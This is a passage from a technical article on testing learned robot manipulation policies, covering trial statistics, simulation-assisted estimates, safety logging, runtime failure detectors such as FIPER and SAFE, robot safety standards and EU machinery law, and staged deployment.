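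Pretraining clearly helped when data were scarce. π0.5 led ACT by 43 percentage points at 25 demonstrations. ACT's lead of 18 points at 100 demonstrations is uncertain, because 40 attempts per policy are too few to reliably detect differences below about 25 points.

The study's design also makes the results harder to explain. Cowling tested the policies in separate stages, so ACT ran in 223 to 394 lux and π0.5 in 117 to 209 lux on later days. Mixing the order of the policies, as Toyota Research Institute did, would have exposed them to more similar light. Every model also trained for a fixed number of steps, so it trained on each recorded moment about one-seventeenth as often with 200 demonstrations as with 12. π0.5 may have levelled off because its training was too short.

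Repeated tests show that a score from ten attempts is imprecise. In twelve cases, Cowling tested the same model twice, with ten attempts each time, and the two scores differed by two successes on average. Of the 120 pairs of attempts from the same arrangement, 40 had different outcomes, close to the 44 expected if every attempt were an independent draw. When two models are tested ten times each, their scores would need to differ by about six successes for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

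A team should use one set of trials to select a candidate and a fresh set to support its claim about the candidate's performance. Cowling, for example, chose the training method for π0.5 after a pilot model succeeded in nine of ten attempts. A second model, trained separately with the same method and data, then scored six and eight out of ten.

The table also pools several training runs, whereas a team releases one trained model. Two Diffusion Policy models trained on the same 100 demonstrations scored 6 of 10 and 0 of 10, and the weaker one scored 0 of 10 again when retested. Retraining on the same recordings can therefore produce a much worse policy, and trials of the old policy don't measure the new one's performance.

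Cowling scored the attempts in person, knowing which model was running, and later checked every score against joint and camera recordings. Of the 1,340 entries, 27 did not match the recordings. Ten of these came from swapped or misplaced rows and left the totals unchanged. Among the others, eleven recorded a failure as a success and only one recorded a success as a failure. One might expect this imbalance from a scorer who hopes the robot will succeed, although the recordings can't show the reason for it.

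The recordings also showed where each policy failed. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts. The arm never started moving in 19 of the 25 failures, so SmolVLA succeeded in 15 of the 21 attempts in which it moved. The demonstrations began with a median pause of 2.8 seconds, and some policies apparently learned to stay still. Removing the pause reduced Diffusion Policy's failures to start from 106 of 110 attempts to 15 of 150.

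The length of the action chunk only partly explains this. Diffusion Policy predicted 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so many of its training examples from the starting pose contained only the pause. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds, which usually included the first movement, and it never froze. But π0.5 predicted only 1.7 seconds and never froze either.

### Adding simulated trials

A simulator that is sometimes wrong can still reduce the number of physical trials, provided the team measures its errors. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for this, and SureSim, published in 2025, applies it to robot policies. The team runs n trials both on the robot and in simulation, from matching starting states, and a much larger number N in simulation only. It then estimates the real success rate as

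simulated rate over N runs + average of (real − simulated) over n pairs

where each outcome counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last term corrects the simulator's average error.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 40 of 50 physical trials and 38 of the 50 matching simulated ones, so the correction is +4 percentage points. If it succeeds in 74% of 2,000 further simulated runs, the estimated real success rate is 78%. The standard error depends mainly on how often the paired outcomes differ. If they differ in four of the 50 pairs, the standard error is about 4.1 points, compared with 5.7 points for the physical trials alone. Reaching 4.1 points without simulation would take about 96 physical trials.

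If the outcomes differ in eight pairs, the standard error returns to about 5.7 points, so the simulated runs no longer help. A version of the method that gives the simulator less weight can limit this loss. The usual formula for the standard error is also rough when there are only a few disagreements, which is why SureSim uses confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

Both sets of starting states must represent the same conditions. If the team simulates dim evenings but runs all its physical trials at noon, the correction applies only to noon. The TRI LBM Team reported simulated and physical results side by side without combining them, and on two tasks the policies did better on the robot than in simulation. For one of these tasks, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit probably explains the difference, because cutting off the physical runs at the same limit lowered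 their success rate to about the simulated level. A team should remove such differences in the rules before pairing results.

### What to record besides success

An attempt can succeed even if the arm hits the table. In Cowling's study, 48 failures involved a collision with the basket, the table or a camera, and 79 more involved knocking the ball out of play. This classification covers only failed attempts, so it doesn't count successful ones in which the arm brushed the basket. Suh and colleagues tested policies with faulty cameras and also found that forces and joint speeds differed between policies and faults with similar success rates.

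A team should therefore log every run in the same way, whatever its outcome. The list should include:

- contact with anything other than the target, and dropped objects
- the highest contact force and joint speed, with the time spent above each limit
- the smallest distance to people, fragile objects and the edge of the workspace
- every human intervention, with its time and reason
- the furthest stage of the task that the robot reached

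Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example of why success and contact should be recorded in separate columns. One pancake-flipping policy succeeded in 11 of 17 runs but collided with something in two of them. Another never collided but succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs. Even so, 23 runs without a collision show only that the true collision rate is below about 12%, at 95% confidence.

They also suggest a way to measure near misses automatically. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must hold during a run, such as "the hand always stays at least 5 cm from the glass". Software calculates the margin by which each run kept or broke the rule. A smallest distance of 7 cm gives a margin of +2 cm, and 3 cm gives −2 cm. A falling average margin can be a sign of trouble before the first collision. On a physical robot, the calculation depends on knowing where the glass is, so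 a camera error can hide a near miss.

Testers should decide before the trials how to score runs in which a person intervenes. If a person grabs the arm just before it reaches a glass, leaving the run out makes the policy look better than it is. If the trials are meant to show that the robot can work alone, that run should count as a failure. The log should also record whether each intervention was made to prevent harm or only to save time.

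### Detecting a failure while it happens

A supervisor can't watch every robot closely, so researchers have built software that tries to recognise a failing run early enough to stop it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which learns only from successful runs. It combines two signs of trouble: unfamiliar observations and scattered actions.

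To recognise unfamiliar observations, FIPER trains a small network on images from successful runs to reproduce the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The difference between the two outputs gives a score, which is higher for unfamiliar images. To measure scatter, FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation. This second score is low when the chunks form two clear groups, such as left and right around a bottle, and high when they spread in all directions. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, summed over the last few decisions, exceed their thresholds.

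Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two physical tasks. The table gives averages for different thresholds. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a fraction of the maximum run time.

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both scores, threshold band for the whole run | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
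| Both scores, constant threshold | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Either score, constant threshold | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

FIPER also comes with a mathematical guarantee that limits false alarms but not missed failures. The guarantee holds for new successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It doesn't cover the separate thresholds in the first row, which gave the best overall result. Even the threshold band produced false alarms in 16% of successful runs, although the target was between 1% and 10%. The tests included altered objects, which probably explains much of the excess.

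False alarms soon outnumber correct ones when the policy is good. In 1,000 runs with 95% success, the detector in the first row would give about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones. The threshold band would give 36 correct alarms and 152 false ones, and miss 14 of the 50 failures. People may start to ignore a detector whose alarms are usually false, as with Tesla's visibility warnings.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models. The detector is a small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, that turns the larger model's internal features into a failure score. It is meant to recognise failure on tasks that were not in its training data. When one failed and one successful run on such tasks were drawn at random in simulation, the failed run had the higher score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

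The physical experiment used 13 tasks, three of them held back for testing, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In the published examples of failed physical runs, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is early enough to ask for help but too late to prevent the drop. In simulation, people marked when each failure began, and some alarms came before that point.

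Failed runs often last until the time limit, so a detector that sums its score over the run may score them higher simply because they are longer. This can make the detector look better than it is. Römer and colleagues found this problem in an earlier detector. One version of *SAFE* also sums its score, so a test should compare successful and failed runs at the same elapsed time.

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, the detector runs every 0.4 seconds, the software needs another 0.1 seconds to react and the arm brakes at 2 m/s². If the danger appears just after a check, the hand travels 25 cm before braking starts and about 6 cm while it brakes. It would hit an object 20 cm away even if the detector never missed a danger. Similarly, an alarm raised 30% of the way through a 30-second run comes at nine seconds, too late to prevent a collision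 at five seconds.

Before release, a team can test a detector in four steps:

1. Set the thresholds on one group of runs and leave them unchanged.
2. Collect new successful runs, including some in changed but harmless conditions, and count false alarms per hour of work.
3. Produce failures with the perturbation tests, and mark the last moment at which a stop would still have prevented harm.
4. Count a failure as detected only if the arm had stopped by that moment.

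Thirty failures, all detected in time, would support a detection rate above 90% for those kinds of failure. The team must also test the stop itself, because an arm that opens its gripper when it stops will drop the glass it was carrying.

### What standards and law require

Neither ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, nor European machinery law sets a minimum success rate or number of trials for a learned policy. Part 1 of the standard's 2025 edition covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application, including the gripper, the objects and the surrounding workspace. Manufacturers and integrators have to assess the hazards and reduce them with measures such as guards, emergency stops and limits on speed and contact force.

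Engineers often design such safety functions to performance level d of another standard, ISO 13849-1, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A robot would have to run for about three million hours, or some 340 years, without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence by running alone. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure rates, taking into account duplicate circuits and automatic self-checks. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network, which is a strong reason to keep the emergency stop and the force limit independent of the policy.

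In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It sets rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. For software that performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also provide for recording data on safety-related decisions and keeping it for a year.

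The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. A policy that only moves cans, behind independent limits on speed and force, would not normally need this assessment. A learned detector might, if people rely on it to stop the arm before it hits someone. The wording is less clear for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, so a manufacturer should settle how it applies before choosing a route to approval.

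### Releasing in stages

Even 299 faultless trials leave room for a failure in every hundred runs, and they cover only the conditions the team thought to include. A staged release limits the harm from what the trials missed. One possible sequence is:

1. The robot works behind a guard or at reduced speed, with an operator at the stop button.
2. It works at normal speed in one place, under supervision and within the tested range of light, objects and camera positions.
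3. It works without constant supervision, while independent limits remain active and software logs failures and changed conditions.
4. The team adds new sites or objects one at a time, after further trials.

Before each stage begins, the team should write down the conditions for moving forward or going back. For example, it might require 300 runs in which no one has to intervene to prevent harm. If the runs are independent, that would put the rate of such interventions below 1% at 95% confidence. The team could also move the robot back a stage after a single serious contact, regardless of its average performance. This sequence of stages is based on reasoning, not on a comparison of release plans.

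The intervention rate depends partly on the operator supervising the trial. A cautious operator may stop a run when the robot would have recovered, while a tired one may react late. Reviewing the recordings afterwards helps to separate the operator's effect from the policy's performance.

Any change to the policy, the cameras or the controller calls for new trials, but some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. To catch changes like the one in the reorganised laboratory, a team can run the same eight standard trials every morning and pause work after two failures. If the normal success rate is 95%, this check stops the robot needlessly on about 6% of days. If the rate has fallen to 65% overnight, the check has an 83% chance of catching the drop that morning.
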